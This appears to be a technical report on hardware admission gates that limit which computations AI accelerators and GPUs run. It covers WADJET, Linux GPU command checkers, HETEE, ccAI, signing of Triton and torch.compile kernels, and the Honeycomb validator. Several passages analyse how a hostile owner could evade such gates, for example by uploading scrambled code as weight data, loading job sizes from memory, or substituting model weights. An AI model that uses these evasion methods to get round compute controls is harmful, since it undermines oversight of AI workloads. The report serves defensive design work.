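The authority can approve a job completely only because the accelerator has a fixed function. It has no loadable kernels, so the 12 writes determine everything about the computation except the contents of the matrices. Those contents are the largest gap for anyone who wants to restrict workloads, because the authority controls the amount and shapes of the arithmetic but not which model the accelerator runs. Software on the processor fills the approved buffers and could replace SmolLM2's weights with those of another model with matrices of the same sizes.

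The guarantee also depends on trusted control of the key, reset and FPGA configuration. On a Zynq-7000 chip, software on the processor can normally reset the FPGA or load a different configuration, including one without a gate. El-Hadedy proposes reserving these controls for TrustZone, the processor's protected mode, but the prototype does not implement this. The prototype gets its key from a setup program on the same board, and El-Hadedy assumes that program is trustworthy.

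The design does not cover physical attacks, so it is much weaker against an owner than against compromised software. The authority and the gate share one secret key, so an owner who extracted it from the chip could seal any job. With public-key signatures, the gate would hold no secret that could create approvals, but checking each signature would probably take longer or need more logic. Even then, the owner could replace the gate's configuration.

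The gate accepts the next job as soon as the accelerator has acknowledged the previous job's last write, even if the accelerator is still computing. The test software waited for each job to finish, but hostile software could send the next one early. If the accelerator rereads its registers during a computation, the second job might change the first while it runs. El-Hadedy leaves it to future work to make the gate wait until the accelerator is idle.

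### Adapting the design to a datacenter GPU

On a datacenter GPU, the doorbell writes would pass through a gate on the register path, but the commands would not, because the GPU fetches them itself. The gate would have to copy those commands into memory that the host cannot change, check the copy, and make the GPU read from there. Some commands would fit in WADJET's 256-byte buffer. On the A40 that Yan and colleagues studied, a command to copy 64 megabytes took only 60 bytes. But small transfers, whose data travels with the commands, would need a much larger buffer.

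Addresses are another difficulty, because WADJET's three buffers never move, whereas a GPU's driver assigns memory as programs run. *Integrity protected command buffer execution* (2025), a US patent, notes that the operating system's part of the driver may rewrite the addresses in commands before submitting them. Any such change would break the authority's seal. The gate would also need to control the page tables, which translate the addresses in commands into physical locations. Otherwise, the host could redirect an approved address to different memory.

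The patent proposes that the GPU itself check a tag on each command. Each tag also covers data that the command points to and a counter that both sides advance together. The last tag includes the total number of commands, so the GPU can detect missing commands at the end. The GPU would notice if an attacker mixed two command lists, but it reads and executes the list piece by piece, so the early commands would already have run. Releasing only whole jobs on a GPU would require holding back the entire command list, because every kernel launch starts work, whereas an incomplete set of writes in a WADJET job starts nothing.

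The patent also has no separate authority, because software in a TEE on the host computes the tags. In a Qualcomm patent application, *Signed Command Stream and Command Execution* (Seetharamaiah, Balci and colleagues, 2022), the driver can sign the commands. Both arrangements can protect a user's commands from tampering, but they don't restrict an owner who controls the signing software.

For a programmable GPU, the authority's seal would have to cover the kernel's machine code as well as its arguments, and the gate would have to keep that code unchanged until it ran. The GPU also serves many command queues at once, and El-Hadedy notes that each stream of jobs would need its own sequence register.

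A ten-microsecond delay would be far more noticeable on a GPU. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) puts the computing time of a typical kernel at about 10 microseconds when an H100 generates text for one user with Qwen-2.5-7B, a mid-sized language model, so the check would take about as long as the kernel itself. For Llama-3.2-1B, Vellaisamy and colleagues measured 19 milliseconds per token on an H100 with a single short prompt. Ten microseconds per launch would add about 8 milliseconds to that if none of the delay overlapped with other work.

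Approving a whole CUDA graph would remove most of this overhead. With graphs, a pass through Qwen-2.5-7B takes 11.78 milliseconds on the H100, so a single ten-microsecond check would add less than 0.1%. Graphs usually require fixed tensor sizes, memory layouts and control flow, so the authority would have a definite sequence to approve. A change in any of these could require a new graph and approval.

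Even a mixture-of-experts model can fit this pattern. Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, ran one with CUDA graphs, using a kernel that handles the 8 selected experts out of 128 in a single launch. Because the experts are chosen inside the kernel, the authority could approve the sequence of kernel launches without knowing which experts each token would use. It could approve the graph once, when the program uploads it, and issue a single-use approval for each launch of the graph. This would limit both the number of passes through the model and the operations in each pass.

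## Reading GPU commands in transit: Linux command checkers, HETEE and ccAI

WADJET's gate doesn't have to interpret jobs, because a trusted authority composes every job in advance. A gate that receives commands straight from an ordinary GPU driver must find the commands in the traffic, work out where each one starts and ends, and recognise the ones that matter.

Linux kernel drivers have checked GPU commands in transit for years, though not to restrict workloads. On some GPUs, a program that can submit any command can also read or overwrite other programs' memory.

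### Command checkers in the Linux kernel

The Raspberry Pi 0 to 3 use a GPU called VideoCore IV, according to *VC4*, Mesa's documentation for an open-source graphics driver. This GPU has no memory management unit (MMU), the hardware that normally translates addresses and confines each program to its own memory. The Linux kernel documentation's *drm/vc4 Broadcom VC4 Graphics Driver* explains that a program could therefore overwrite system memory by making the GPU draw a picture there, or read system memory by giving it to the GPU as a list of shapes.

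To prevent this, the driver checks the commands that sort a scene's shapes into screen tiles. It accepts only commands on an allowlist and confirms that every address falls inside a buffer belonging to the job. The driver copies the commands as it checks them, and the GPU reads only the copy, so a program gains nothing by changing the original afterwards. The driver itself writes the commands that draw each tile, because there are few valid configurations and checking a program's version would be hard to get right and take a lot of processor time.

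The driver also validates shaders, the graphics counterpart of kernels, by checking their machine code to confirm that all memory accesses stay within bounds. It does this only once, when a program creates the buffer that holds the shader, because it then blocks every way of changing that buffer. The program cannot map the buffer into its own memory, share it with another device's driver or make the GPU draw into it. An admission gate that blocked changes in the same way could check a kernel's hash once and rely on the result at every launch.

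The Linux driver for older AMD Radeon cards also checks command streams to protect memory. It compares register writes with a list of safe registers for each chip generation and replaces references to buffers with real addresses. It also rejects any job that would draw an image too large for its buffer.

Intel's graphics hardware has its own command check, but on some generations the check is too strict, and the hardware ignores certain register commands that ordinary programs need for some graphics features. Volkin (2013) wrote a software parser for Intel's Linux driver to solve this. The parser scans a program's commands and, if it finds them safe, submits them as trusted, which turns off the hardware's check. A mistake in the parser could therefore let through a harmful command that the hardware would have blocked.

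The parser rejects commands that only the driver should use and commands that touch privileged memory. It also checks register accesses against an allowlist, which for some registers restricts the value too. On Intel's Haswell processors, for example, a program may set only a single bit in one of the registers it can write to. The value must be in the command itself, because the parser would not see a value that the GPU loaded from memory. An admission gate would need rules like these for configuration commands.

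The parser is much less strict about everything else. Its tables list only the commands that need special treatment, and it skips the others by reading their length. It also skips GPGPU_WALKER, the command that starts a compute kernel, without examining the kernel or the size of the job. *Memory Management and Command Submission*, part of the driver's documentation, describes the parser as looking for "privilege violations", and a program that stays within its own memory can compute anything without committing one.

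gVirt applies similar checks to let several virtual machines share one Intel GPU. El-Hadedy describes it as trusted software that inspects command buffers as the virtual machines submit them. To stop a virtual machine from changing commands after inspection, gVirt copies the main command queue and makes the other command buffers read-only until the GPU has finished with them. Its designers reported up to 95% of native performance on GPU-heavy workloads.

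### Why later GPUs need fewer checks

Most later GPUs have separate page tables for each program. The hardware looks up every address in the tables of the program that submitted the work, so a bad address causes an error instead of reaching another program's memory. The driver no longer has to read commands to find out which memory they use. On cards with this protection, the Radeon driver checks far less. Intel's Gen9 graphics can enforce most command security in hardware, and the current version of Volkin's parser repeats only the register checks there.

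The successor to the Raspberry Pi's VideoCore IV made only part of this change. It has an MMU, but switching between page tables is slow and each set can occupy 4 MB of contiguous memory. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *drm/v3d Broadcom V3D Graphics Driver*, the driver therefore puts every program's buffers in one address space. The hardware can hide one program's memory from another, but the driver does not yet use this feature.

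Memory protection does the Linux checkers' job better than they did, but it does not help an admission gate, which has to restrict what a program computes with its own memory. Memory protection also made it safe for programs to submit jobs directly to the GPU. The older checkers could inspect every job because programs had to submit jobs through the Linux kernel. Applications on a modern Nvidia GPU no longer do this, so an admission gate would have to restore a checkpoint that GPU makers had good reasons to remove.

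### HETEE: moving the driver behind the gate

*Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2019) presents HETEE, a design that avoids parsing GPU commands. HETEE puts the GPUs in a tamper-resistant box with a PCIe switch and a small computer called the security controller. The controller configures the switch to connect each GPU either to the host or to itself. While a GPU is connected to the controller, the host cannot see it.

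The GPU's driver, CUDA and a machine-learning framework such as TensorFlow run on the controller. The host sends requests through a queue in the controller's memory. It uses separate requests to ask for GPUs, deliver an encrypted and signed program, and deliver encrypted data. The controller verifies and decrypts the program, runs it, and returns encrypted results. HETEE can use unmodified GPUs and drivers, but developers have to package their work for its interface.

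An admission gate built this way could compare whole programs with its allowlist. The thousands of kernel launches per token would pass between the controller and the GPU after the check, so a slow check would delay only the start of the program. The gate would not need to parse Nvidia's command format, because Nvidia's driver would produce the commands behind the gate.

HETEE would need several changes to serve as an admission gate. Its controller verifies that a program came from the user, but it would instead have to verify an approval authority's signature. HETEE would also have to stop returning GPUs to the host when nobody needs them for protected work, because the host can then run anything on them. The allowlist would have to exclude programs that accept further code as data, such as a general Python interpreter, because approving one would also approve any program it was given.

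The controller's software is another weakness. The controller needs a full operating system, CUDA and a machine-learning framework, and a flaw in any of them could let an approved program take it over. Zhu and colleagues leave trimming this software to future work.

The HETEE prototype tests the design's speed but not its isolation. It has four Nvidia Tesla M40 GPUs and a controller on an FPGA board with two 600 MHz Arm cores. The researchers could not find a version of Nvidia's driver that would run on those cores, so the board decrypted and verified each task, then sent it back to the host, where the GPU software ran as usual. The prototype also used a simpler PCIe switch than the design requires.

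On six image-recognition networks, the prototype reduced throughput by an average of 12.34% for inference and 9.87% for training. A single inference took 121.4% longer on average. Copying tasks between the board and the host took 14.6% of the total time, and a full version would avoid this copying.

HETEE slowed small jobs the most. AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, ran at 60% of its unprotected speed on one GPU when it processed 16 images at a time. With four GPUs it reached only 61% of the unprotected single-GPU speed, while four unprotected GPUs reached 157%. ResNet152, a much deeper network, scaled far better, to 290% with HETEE and 331% without. The path through the controller seems to limit jobs that need a lot of data for little computation. Text generation should load it less, because a typical prompt is a few kilobytes, compared with about 150 kilobytes for one AlexNet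 image.

Zhu and colleagues estimate the extra hardware for eight GPUs at $2,779. That was about 4% of the price of eight Tesla V100s, then Nvidia's leading data-centre GPU.

### ccAI: filtering packets by their headers

*ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the driver on the host and places a security controller directly in front of the accelerator. It is designed to protect a cloud customer whose software runs in a TEE that covers a whole virtual machine. The customer's applications and drivers need no changes. A software module added to the virtual machine encrypts sensitive data and sends the controller instructions for handling it.

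Every PCIe packet has a header that gives its type, sender, recipient and, for a read or write request, the memory address. ccAI's filter looks up these fields in two tables of rules. It uses the first to block packets from unauthorised senders and the second to determine how to treat the rest.

| Packet | What the controller does |
|---|---|
| Request from an unauthorised sender | Blocks it |
| Sensitive data or code, such as model weights | Checks its integrity and encrypts or decrypts it |
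| Non-sensitive code, commands and register values | Checks integrity and, for some registers, whether the value is valid |
| Interrupts and routine status reads | Passes them on |

The filter mostly recognises these types by address. For example, one rule might cover writes to the range reserved for sensitive data, and another writes to the range for commands. The controller also checks a few register values, such as the location of the accelerator's page tables, but it does not work out what computation the commands describe. The integrity check confirms that the contents came unchanged from the customer's virtual machine. An admission gate could not rely on this check, because it might have to restrict the customer.

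This limited interpretation makes ccAI easy to adapt. Every PCIe device uses the same packet format, so the filter did not need a separate parser for each accelerator. Wang and colleagues built the controller on an Intel Agilex 7 FPGA and ran language models on five accelerators, three from Nvidia (including an A100) and one each from Tenstorrent and Enflame.

The overhead was also low: on an A100 running Llama-2-7B, ccAI increased total response time by 0.05% to 5.67%, with the larger increases for large batches. On the five accelerators, with one prompt at a time, the increase never exceeded 2.40%. These results depend heavily on optimisation. Wang and colleagues combined many small exchanges with the controller, used the processor's built-in encryption instructions and spread the work over several cores. Together these changes cut latency by about 89%, so a gate that had to consult software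 about every transfer could be very slow.

Filtering took up little of the hardware. The packet filter used 11,300 of the controller's 218,600 lookup tables, while the circuits for encryption and other packet handling used 175,500. A gate could therefore enforce rules about senders and addresses with little hardware, but the measurements do not show how much hardware parsing GPU commands would need.

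ccAI checks the order of packets and detects missing or repeated ones. However, as El-Hadedy notes, it passes each packet on as soon as that packet has been checked. Unlike WADJET, it can let part of a job into the accelerator before a later part fails.

### Following a forbidden kernel across the link

An attempt to evade a gate illustrates the difference between filtering packets and judging workloads. Suppose a host has an Nvidia GPU like the A40 described earlier, with a gate on its PCIe link, and tries to run a matrix-multiplication kernel that is not on the allowlist.

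The driver first uploads the kernel's machine code. The GPU's copy engine fetches the code by DMA, just as it fetches weights, and nothing in the packets identifies it as code. A small kernel might travel inside the command stream, as other short copies do. PCIe splits transfers into packets of no more than 4 KB, and often only 256 bytes. To compute the kernel's hash, the gate must reassemble the packets and know where the kernel begins and ends. An H100's link can carry about 64 GB per second in each direction, which leaves about 4 nanoseconds for each 256-byte packet.

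Even hashing every transfer would not be enough. The host could scramble the forbidden code, upload it as a matrix of weights, and use an approved kernel to unscramble it in the GPU's memory, so the unscrambled code would never cross the link. Preventing this would require some assurance that kernels cannot write to memory from which the GPU later fetches instructions.

To identify commands, the gate can record the queue entry that gives their address and length, because that write crosses the link. But the replies to the GPU's reads contain a tag for the original request, not the full address, so the gate must remember which address each tag refers to. It also needs the GPU's page tables, because the queue entry contains an address as the GPU's programs see it, while the read request contains a PCIe bus address. If the gate matches a reply to the wrong address, it could treat commands as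 ordinary data.

The buffer may not contain everything the gate needs to check. On Intel GPUs, for instance, one command makes the GPU continue reading in another buffer, and the parser needs special code to handle it. Commands can also take values from memory. The register allowlist in Volkin's parser includes the three registers that hold a compute job's dimensions, and the GPU may load them from memory, so a program can start a job whose size never appears in its commands. A program could easily evade a limit on total operations this way unless the gate also read those values and kept them from changing.

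The host might also change the commands after the gate has approved them. As before, the remedy is a copy that the host cannot change. A gate on the link would have to fetch the command list itself to make this copy. It could not just hold back the replies to the GPU's reads, because the GPU might not request the end of the list until it has received the beginning.

Finally, the GPU can create work without the host. CUDA lets a kernel launch other kernels from inside the GPU. A kernel can also keep running and repeatedly take new instructions from memory, so a single launch can cover any amount of work. The gate would receive the first launch and perhaps some data transfers, but no separate command for each computation.

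All of this works only if the gate can read the traffic. In Nvidia's confidential computing mode, software encrypts data that crosses the PCIe link, because the mode treats the link as an untrusted path between two trusted processors, as Gu and colleagues describe it. A gate on the link also misses anything that reaches the GPU by another route.

### What drivers would have to change

Changes to the driver could remove many of these difficulties. The VC4 and Intel drivers already contain small versions of some of them.

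| Change | Problem it addresses | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep command buffers in a reserved area and let the GPU read only the gate's copy | Finding commands; changes after the check | The VC4 driver's checked copy |
| Declare each code upload, with its length and hash, and make code memory read-only | Code that looks like data | The VC4 driver's fixed shader buffers |
| Put job sizes in the command instead of loading them from memory | Sizes that the gate cannot see | Intel's rule for restricted registers |
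| Disable launches by the GPU itself | Work that never crosses the link | None in the systems above |
| Publish the command format for every GPU generation | Commands that the gate cannot interpret | Intel's open-source driver |

The owner controls the host and can replace its driver, so the gate would have to block any work that did not follow these rules. It could enforce the first rule by blocking queue entries that point outside the reserved area, if the queue can only be changed over the link. It could not enforce the second rule on its own, because a kernel that is already running can write to the GPU's memory without using the link. The GPU's page tables would have to protect the code, and the gate would have to control those tables or rely on the firmware that does.

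Some programs would also lose features they use. A program that uses the GPU to calculate the size of its next job would have to send that size back to the host and wait for a new command. The delay would especially affect models whose later work depends on earlier results. Developers could sometimes avoid it with a kernel that handles several cases in one launch, but the commands passing through the gate would then reveal less about which computation took place.

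Whether the command format is public depends on the manufacturer. Wang and Oswald note that AMD and Intel provide open-source drivers for some platforms, while Nvidia, Arm and Qualcomm typically keep theirs closed. Researchers who study closed GPUs often have to infer how they work from experiments.

In 2022 Nvidia published the source code of its Linux kernel modules, the part of the driver that sets up memory and command queues. It also publishes class headers, files that list the names, numbers and fields of commands for particular engines and GPU generations. These are enough for a parser to separate many commands and recognise common ones, such as a copy or a kernel launch.

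But the code that produces most compute commands is in Nvidia's closed CUDA libraries, and important control functions are in closed firmware. The class headers rarely explain what a command does or how it interacts with others. Nvidia also hasn't published the full binary encoding of its GPU instructions, which a gate would need to examine an unfamiliar kernel.

An outside developer would also have to update the parser for every new GPU generation. Intel's parser has separate tables for different generations and engines, even though Intel designed the hardware and needed to check only a few types of command. Nvidia could maintain a parser for its own GPUs far more easily than an outsider. But Nvidia has less reason to put the parser on the PCIe link, because it can change the GPU itself. It could check commands inside the GPU after the GPU has decoded them, where the gate would not have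 to match tags to addresses or guess which transfers contain code.

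## Triton and torch.compile: signing kernels that are generated at run time

Many PyTorch programs use `torch.compile`, a function introduced in PyTorch 2 in March 2023, to replace some of a model's ready-made kernels with new ones built for that model. The programs generate these kernels as they run, so nobody could have signed them beforehand, and a strict gate would refuse them.

Banning generated kernels would avoid the problem but reduce speed. *PyTorch 2* (Ansel, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that `torch.compile` produced average speedups of 2.27 times for inference and 1.41 times for training across more than 180 models on an Nvidia A100. The gain depends heavily on the workload. In *Deep Learning Compilers*, Wen, Wang and Jiao (2026) timed five small test programs on an Nvidia RTX A6000. A chain of simple element-by-element operations ran 8.21 times faster after compilation,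 but an attention block, a central component of language models, ran no faster because it already spent most of its time in well-optimised library kernels.

### How torch.compile produces a kernel

Suppose one layer of a model multiplies two matrices, adds a third and replaces negative numbers with zero. Normally PyTorch launches a separate ready-made kernel for each of the three operations, and each kernel writes its result to the GPU's memory for the next one to read.

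With `torch.compile`, TorchDynamo intercepts the layer's code just before Python executes it and records the tensor operations as a graph. If it reaches something it cannot record, such as saving a file, it ends the graph there and starts another afterwards. It also records guards, the conditions under which the graph remains valid, such as the number format and shape of the inputs. If a later input fails the guards, TorchDynamo traces and compiles the code again.

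Inductor, the code generator, then looks for operations it can fuse into one kernel. In this layer, it could fuse the addition with the replacement of negative numbers, which saves a trip to memory, or fuse both with the matrix multiplication. According to *PyGraph* (2025), Inductor either generates a kernel for each operation or calls a library such as cuBLAS. A compiled model therefore usually mixes new kernels with ones that the library's maker could have signed.

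Inductor writes its new kernels in Triton, an open-source language for GPU programs that looks like Python. Triton's compiler translates them in stages and saves the result of each. Red Hat's *Understanding Triton Cache* (2025) lists the saved files for an Nvidia GPU, which include two intermediate forms specific to Triton, one for the compiler LLVM, a PTX file and a cubin file. PTX is Nvidia's assembly-like language, which GPUs don't execute directly. The cubin contains the machine code and is the only one of these files that a gate on the host interface would receive.

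### What causes a new binary

Triton stores each cubin under a key. According to *Trident*, the key includes the argument types, any values the compiler treats as constants, and the launch options. If any of these changes, Triton compiles the kernel again.

Changed tensor shapes are a common cause of recompilation. Wen and colleagues ran their element-by-element program on four new sizes. When they let the compiler specialise, it took 2.5 seconds in total to build a new version for each size. A single version that accepted any size took 0.8 seconds to build and needed no further compilation, but it ran 3.2% to 10.8% slower than the specialised ones.

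Autotuning produces many more binaries. A matrix-multiplication kernel works through its matrices in tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrices and the GPU, so the autotuner compiles several versions and times them. The documentation page *torch.compile integration* for vLLM, a widely used open-source program that runs language models, includes an autotuning log for one small multiplication. The log lists nine Triton kernels, numbered as high as 16, and one library kernel. The fastest Triton kernel took 0.0130 milliseconds, and the library kernel took 0.0160.

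The GPU has to run every candidate to time it, so the approval authority would have to approve the slow candidates as well as the fastest one, or developers would have to tune their kernels on a machine without a gate.

A new type of GPU also needs new binaries, because a cubin contains machine code for a particular GPU generation. Some software avoids this by shipping PTX, which Nvidia's driver compiles for whichever GPU it finds. A signature on the PTX would not match the machine code that reaches the GPU, and a driver update could change that code without any change to the PTX. A gate would have to accept only finished machine code, and the driver would have to stop compiling kernels outside the approval process. Nvidia is also developing a second way to compile Triton to machine code, through a format called CUDA Tile IR. Users will be able to select it for individual kernels, so the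 same source code could produce another set of binaries.

A finished model can still have few distinct pieces to compile. vLLM splits Llama-3.2-1B into 17 pieces between its attention operations, but the middle layers are identical, so only three pieces are distinct. Each piece can contain several kernels. Specialising for four batch sizes as well (here, batch size means the number of tokens the model processes at once) would raise the number of distinct pieces to at most 15.

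Compilation usually takes seconds. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) measured it during vLLM's start-up on an H100, and *DLCB* (2026) gives a median for TorchVision, a standard collection of image models.

| Work | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First run of a small test program, including compilation | 0.6 to 2.5 seconds | Wen and colleagues |
| Compiling a TorchVision model | 9.4 seconds (median) | *DLCB* |
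| Compiling and timing candidates for one matrix multiplication | 9.6 seconds | vLLM |
| Generating and saving a language model's compiled graphs | 11 to 21 seconds | Kabakibo and colleagues |

An automatic check could fit into a process of this length without much disruption. A human reviewer could not.

### Compiling ahead of time and signing the result

Production inference suits ahead-of-time approval because operators already try to finish compiling before they serve any users. vLLM guarantees that no user request will trigger a compilation, and it saves the compiled files in a directory that works on any machine with the same environment. For services that add machines when demand rises, Govedič, Zou and colleagues recommend generating this directory once and sharing it (*Introduction to torch.compile and How It Works with vLLM*). An authority could sign the files when they are generated.

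*Foundry* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes something even closer to a signable package. Foundry runs a model once in advance and saves its CUDA graphs along with the machine code they need, including code from closed libraries such as cuBLAS. It indexes each binary by its hash. For Qwen3-235B, a large mixture-of-experts model, the archive contains 512 graphs, one for each batch size from 1 to 512. It takes up 2.2 GB, including 1.4 GB of kernel binaries.

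Liu and colleagues built Foundry to make models start faster, and it does not check who produced an archive. But the faster startup would give operators a reason to accept signed archives. Excluding the time to load weights, Foundry prepares Qwen3-235B in 3.9 seconds, compared with about ten minutes for vLLM. It can also create the archive for a multi-GPU deployment on a single GPU, so an authority could recreate the archive without a large cluster.

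Foundry would also ease one difficulty in adapting WADJET to GPUs, which is that GPU memory addresses change. It reserves a range of virtual addresses at a fixed location and assigns them in the same order each time. The addresses in a kernel's arguments then stay the same, so a signature could cover the arguments as well as the code. The gate would still need to control the page tables.

However, the signature would have to cover more than the layout of each graph. Foundry found only 12 to 25 different layouts among the 512 graphs of each model it tested. It builds one graph for each layout, then replaces the kernels, arguments and launch sizes to suit the current batch. If the authority signed only the layout, the owner could substitute a different kernel at that stage, so the authority would have to sign every permitted set of replacements. The gate would also need to allow for details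 that differ between GPUs, such as each GPU's number in the group. Foundry concentrates on generating tokens, so the kernels that process the user's prompt would need separate approval.

A signature on a software package does not cover the kernels that the software compiles later. Microsoft describes signed packages that contain a model and the software to run it, but when vLLM starts from one of these packages, it still runs `torch.compile`, which produces kernels that were not in the package when it was signed.

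Other tools also compile ahead of time. AOTInductor packages a compiled PyTorch model as a library file, and Amazon's Neuron compiler produces executable files for the company's own AI chips. The main drawback of such tools is that they may not accept a model as its developers wrote it. JAX, a framework designed around Google's XLA compiler, does not allow ordinary Python branches that depend on the data in compiled functions. PyTorch developers have never had to follow such rules. An earlier PyTorch tool, TorchScript, accepted only a subset of Python, and Ansel and colleagues report that it worked on about half of the real-world models in a standard benchmark. They had also heard of developers spending weeks or months converting a large model.

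Inputs with unexpected shapes need not cause a refusal. DLCB compiles kernels in advance that accept changing sizes, and it never recompiles them when a new size appears. Its median compile time was 0.84 seconds, against 9.4 seconds for `torch.compile` on the same models. PyTorch could also fall back on signed library kernels when no approved kernel fits. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that this fallback would hardly slow a program dominated by large matrix multiplications, but could make a series of small operations several times slower.

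Approving kernels ahead of time works much less well for research. The element-by-element program in Wen and colleagues' tests saved just under a millisecond per run, so it had to run 1,843 times to make up for the time spent compiling it. If approval added a minute, the program would need about 62,000 more runs to break even. A researcher who changes a kernel after a few runs would never make up the delay.

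### Approving templates instead of finished kernels

An authority could reduce the number of requests by approving a kernel template and the permitted values of its parameters. The nine Triton kernels in vLLM's log differ only in their tile sizes, the number of loading steps they overlap, and the number of thread groups. The log contains three values for each of two tile dimensions, four for the loading steps and three for the thread groups, giving 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 108 possible combinations.

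The gate couldn't check these values, because the compiler has already fixed them in the machine code. But the authority could compile all 108 versions in advance for each GPU type and number format, and sign those that compile. Developers could then tune a matrix multiplication at full speed without asking for approval.

Templates cover matrix multiplication and attention fairly well because developers reuse the same few designs. They work poorly for the kernels that Inductor creates by fusing small operations, because those operations can be combined in so many ways. With 20 basic operations, there are 3.2 million chains of five. A researcher who invents a new attention method would also need a new template, and would again have to wait for approval.

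### Signing the compiler's output automatically

If an authority trusted the compiler, the compiler could sign each kernel as it produced it. Apple has imposed similar restrictions for years: an iPhone app can normally execute only signed machine code, and JIT compilation is limited to exceptions such as the JavaScript engines in web browsers.

The neural engine, the AI accelerator in Apple's phones and computers, seems to rely on a trusted compiler. *Entitlement boundary*, a chapter in an unofficial guide based on reverse engineering, describes the process on Apple's M1 chip. An app submits its neural network in an intermediate language to a system service, which compiles it and signs the result. Apple's driver checks the signature before loading the program onto the engine, and it rejects machine code that an app has compiled itself.

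*Security and isolation*, another chapter, describes two further checks in the driver. One compares the program's file with a system list of trusted files and confirms that the program in memory still comes from that file, which prevents an app from swapping the contents after the check. The other stops one app from using another app's program. The engine's firmware checks only that the program is correctly structured, so the protection depends on the driver. These details come from outside researchers, not Apple, so they are less certain than a published specification.

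Apple's arrangement controls who produces the machine code but places little restriction on what the code is for. According to the guide, an app can run anything the system's compiler accepts. A signing compiler for Triton would likewise approve almost any computation a GPU can perform, unless it had its own rules restricting workloads. It is well placed to apply such rules because it receives the operations, and often their sizes, before they become machine code. For example, it could refuse a training operation or insert instructions that count the work done. An automatic checker like Honeycomb could also examine each kernel before the compiler signed it.

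The neural engine also doesn't have to support as much as a data-centre GPU. It runs a limited set of operations, and Apple's software sends unsupported ones, such as three-dimensional convolutions, to the main processor or the graphics processor. It handles changing shapes by compiling a few fixed sizes in advance and choosing the nearest. A gated GPU would have to support everything researchers need, since there would be no ungated GPU to run what it couldn't.

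The owner of an AI server can replace the driver, so the gate itself would have to verify the signatures, and the compiler and its signing key would have to be in a TEE. The authority could release the key only after an attestation report showed that the TEE contained an approved compiler. The TEE should receive the graph or the Triton code but not the developer's Python program, because a hostile program running beside the key might steal it.

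The amount of code inside the TEE is a serious weakness. The TEE would contain Triton, LLVM and Nvidia's closed-source assembler, and a flaw in any of them could produce signed machine code that breaks the rules. Wen and colleagues cite automated tests that have found bugs in several AI compilers, including PyTorch's. Triton also lets programmers insert PTX directly into a kernel, and the signing compiler would have to reject that PTX or check it separately.

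This is still the best option for daily research, because the compiler could sign a changed kernel within seconds. Autotuning would also work, since the compiler could sign every candidate kernel. Production services could use the same compiler, but they need it less.

### Letting an approver repeat the build

A reproducible build would let the authority avoid trusting the developer's compiler. The developer would submit the source code and the compiled kernels, and the authority would recompile the source and check that its output matches them byte for byte.

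Both sides would have to use exactly the same inputs. vLLM already tracks many of these to check whether it can reuse its saved files, including its own settings, PyTorch's settings and every source file that Dynamo traced (13 for Llama-3.2-1B). An authority would also need the same compiler versions and target GPU. Debugging information could also be a problem, since it may include file paths that differ between machines.

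Autotuning makes an exact repeat less likely because it chooses kernels by timing them. In vLLM's log, the two fastest kernels were only 3% apart, so a slight disturbance could change which one is chosen. The developer could avoid this by submitting the chosen settings, and the authority would then not have to compile and time the other candidates.

A matching build proves only that the kernel came from the source code. Someone still has to decide whether that source code is acceptable, and the number of available reviewers limits how often new code can be reviewed. Reproducible builds therefore suit a production service that updates its kernels every few weeks. A research group could automate the rebuilding but might not be able to automate the review.

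### Kernels written by AI systems

AI systems have also begun to write kernels, which adds to the amount of unsigned code. Red Hat's *From hand-tuned to generated* (2026) compares hand-written Triton kernels with kernels generated by compilers and by two AI tools, KernelLLM and Makora Generate. The practical reason it gives for automating the work is that hand-tuned kernels are expensive to write and maintain as models and hardware change.

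*Dr. Kernel* (2026) trains language models to write Triton kernels through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts. It compares the resulting kernels with both ordinary PyTorch and `torch.compile`, and finds less room for improvement over `torch.compile`. Measuring a kernel's speed requires running it, so a system that writes, tests and revises kernels can produce a long series of new binaries, most of which nobody will use again.

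A signing compiler treats an AI-written kernel like any other, but human reviewers would receive far more code, much of it without an author who can explain it. AI systems could help with the reviewing, but an owner could also use them to search for a kernel that complies with a rule's wording but defeats its purpose.

### A slower mode for unsigned code

A gate could let researchers run unsigned kernels but limit how much computing they get. It could slow the accelerator, for instance by restricting its fast on-chip memory, as Ma and Forzani propose. Restricting that memory would interfere with the research, though, because a kernel's best tile size depends on how much of it is available. A kernel tuned in the slow mode might be badly tuned at full speed.

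A limit on time would avoid this. Unsigned kernels might run at full speed for 5% of the day, or 72 minutes, which would be enough for many short tests. But owners can combine accelerators. Twenty taking turns would provide as much unapproved computing as one accelerator running around the clock, and 20,000 would provide as much as 1,000.

The gate could make unsigned code less useful by blocking an accelerator's fast connections to other accelerators while that code is running. Developers could still test kernels and small models on each accelerator, but they could not easily train a large model across many of them. The restriction would also stop researchers from testing a new training method at full scale before it was approved. To do so, they would need a signing compiler that could approve changed code the same day, and an authority willing to rely on the compiler's automatic rules.

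## Honeycomb: checking what a GPU kernel does instead of who signed it

A signature identifies who approved a kernel, but not what the kernel does. Honeycomb analyses a kernel's machine code to find which memory the kernel can reach, and admits the kernel only if it stays within its permitted memory. Nobody has to sign the kernel, so this kind of gate could also admit kernels that a compiler generates at run time.

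Mai and colleagues built Honeycomb so that customers who do not trust each other could share an AMD GPU. Its validator checks the finished machine code, so a faulty or malicious compiler cannot get a dangerous kernel past it. This is a large advantage over a signing compiler, because the approval authority has to trust only the validator's roughly 12,000 lines of code instead of the compiler's millions.

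### How the validator analyses a kernel

The validator decodes the kernel's instructions and rebuilds the control flow (which instructions can follow which) and the data flow (where each value comes from). It rejects a kernel that reads a register before writing to it, since the register might still hold another program's data. Every branch must lead to a valid instruction in the kernel. The validator also rejects indirect branches, whose destinations depend on values computed while the kernel runs.

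The validator then writes a formula for the address each memory instruction uses. In most GPU kernels the address is an affine function of the thread and loop indices, meaning a fixed offset plus a constant multiple of each index. The validator can find the lowest and highest possible addresses from the limits on each index.

Finally, it compares that range with the four regions into which Honeycomb divides a program's GPU memory. Kernels may freely change only the private region. A second region holds their code and launch arguments, which they can read but not overwrite. The other two protect Honeycomb's data and the values that kernels set aside when they run out of registers.

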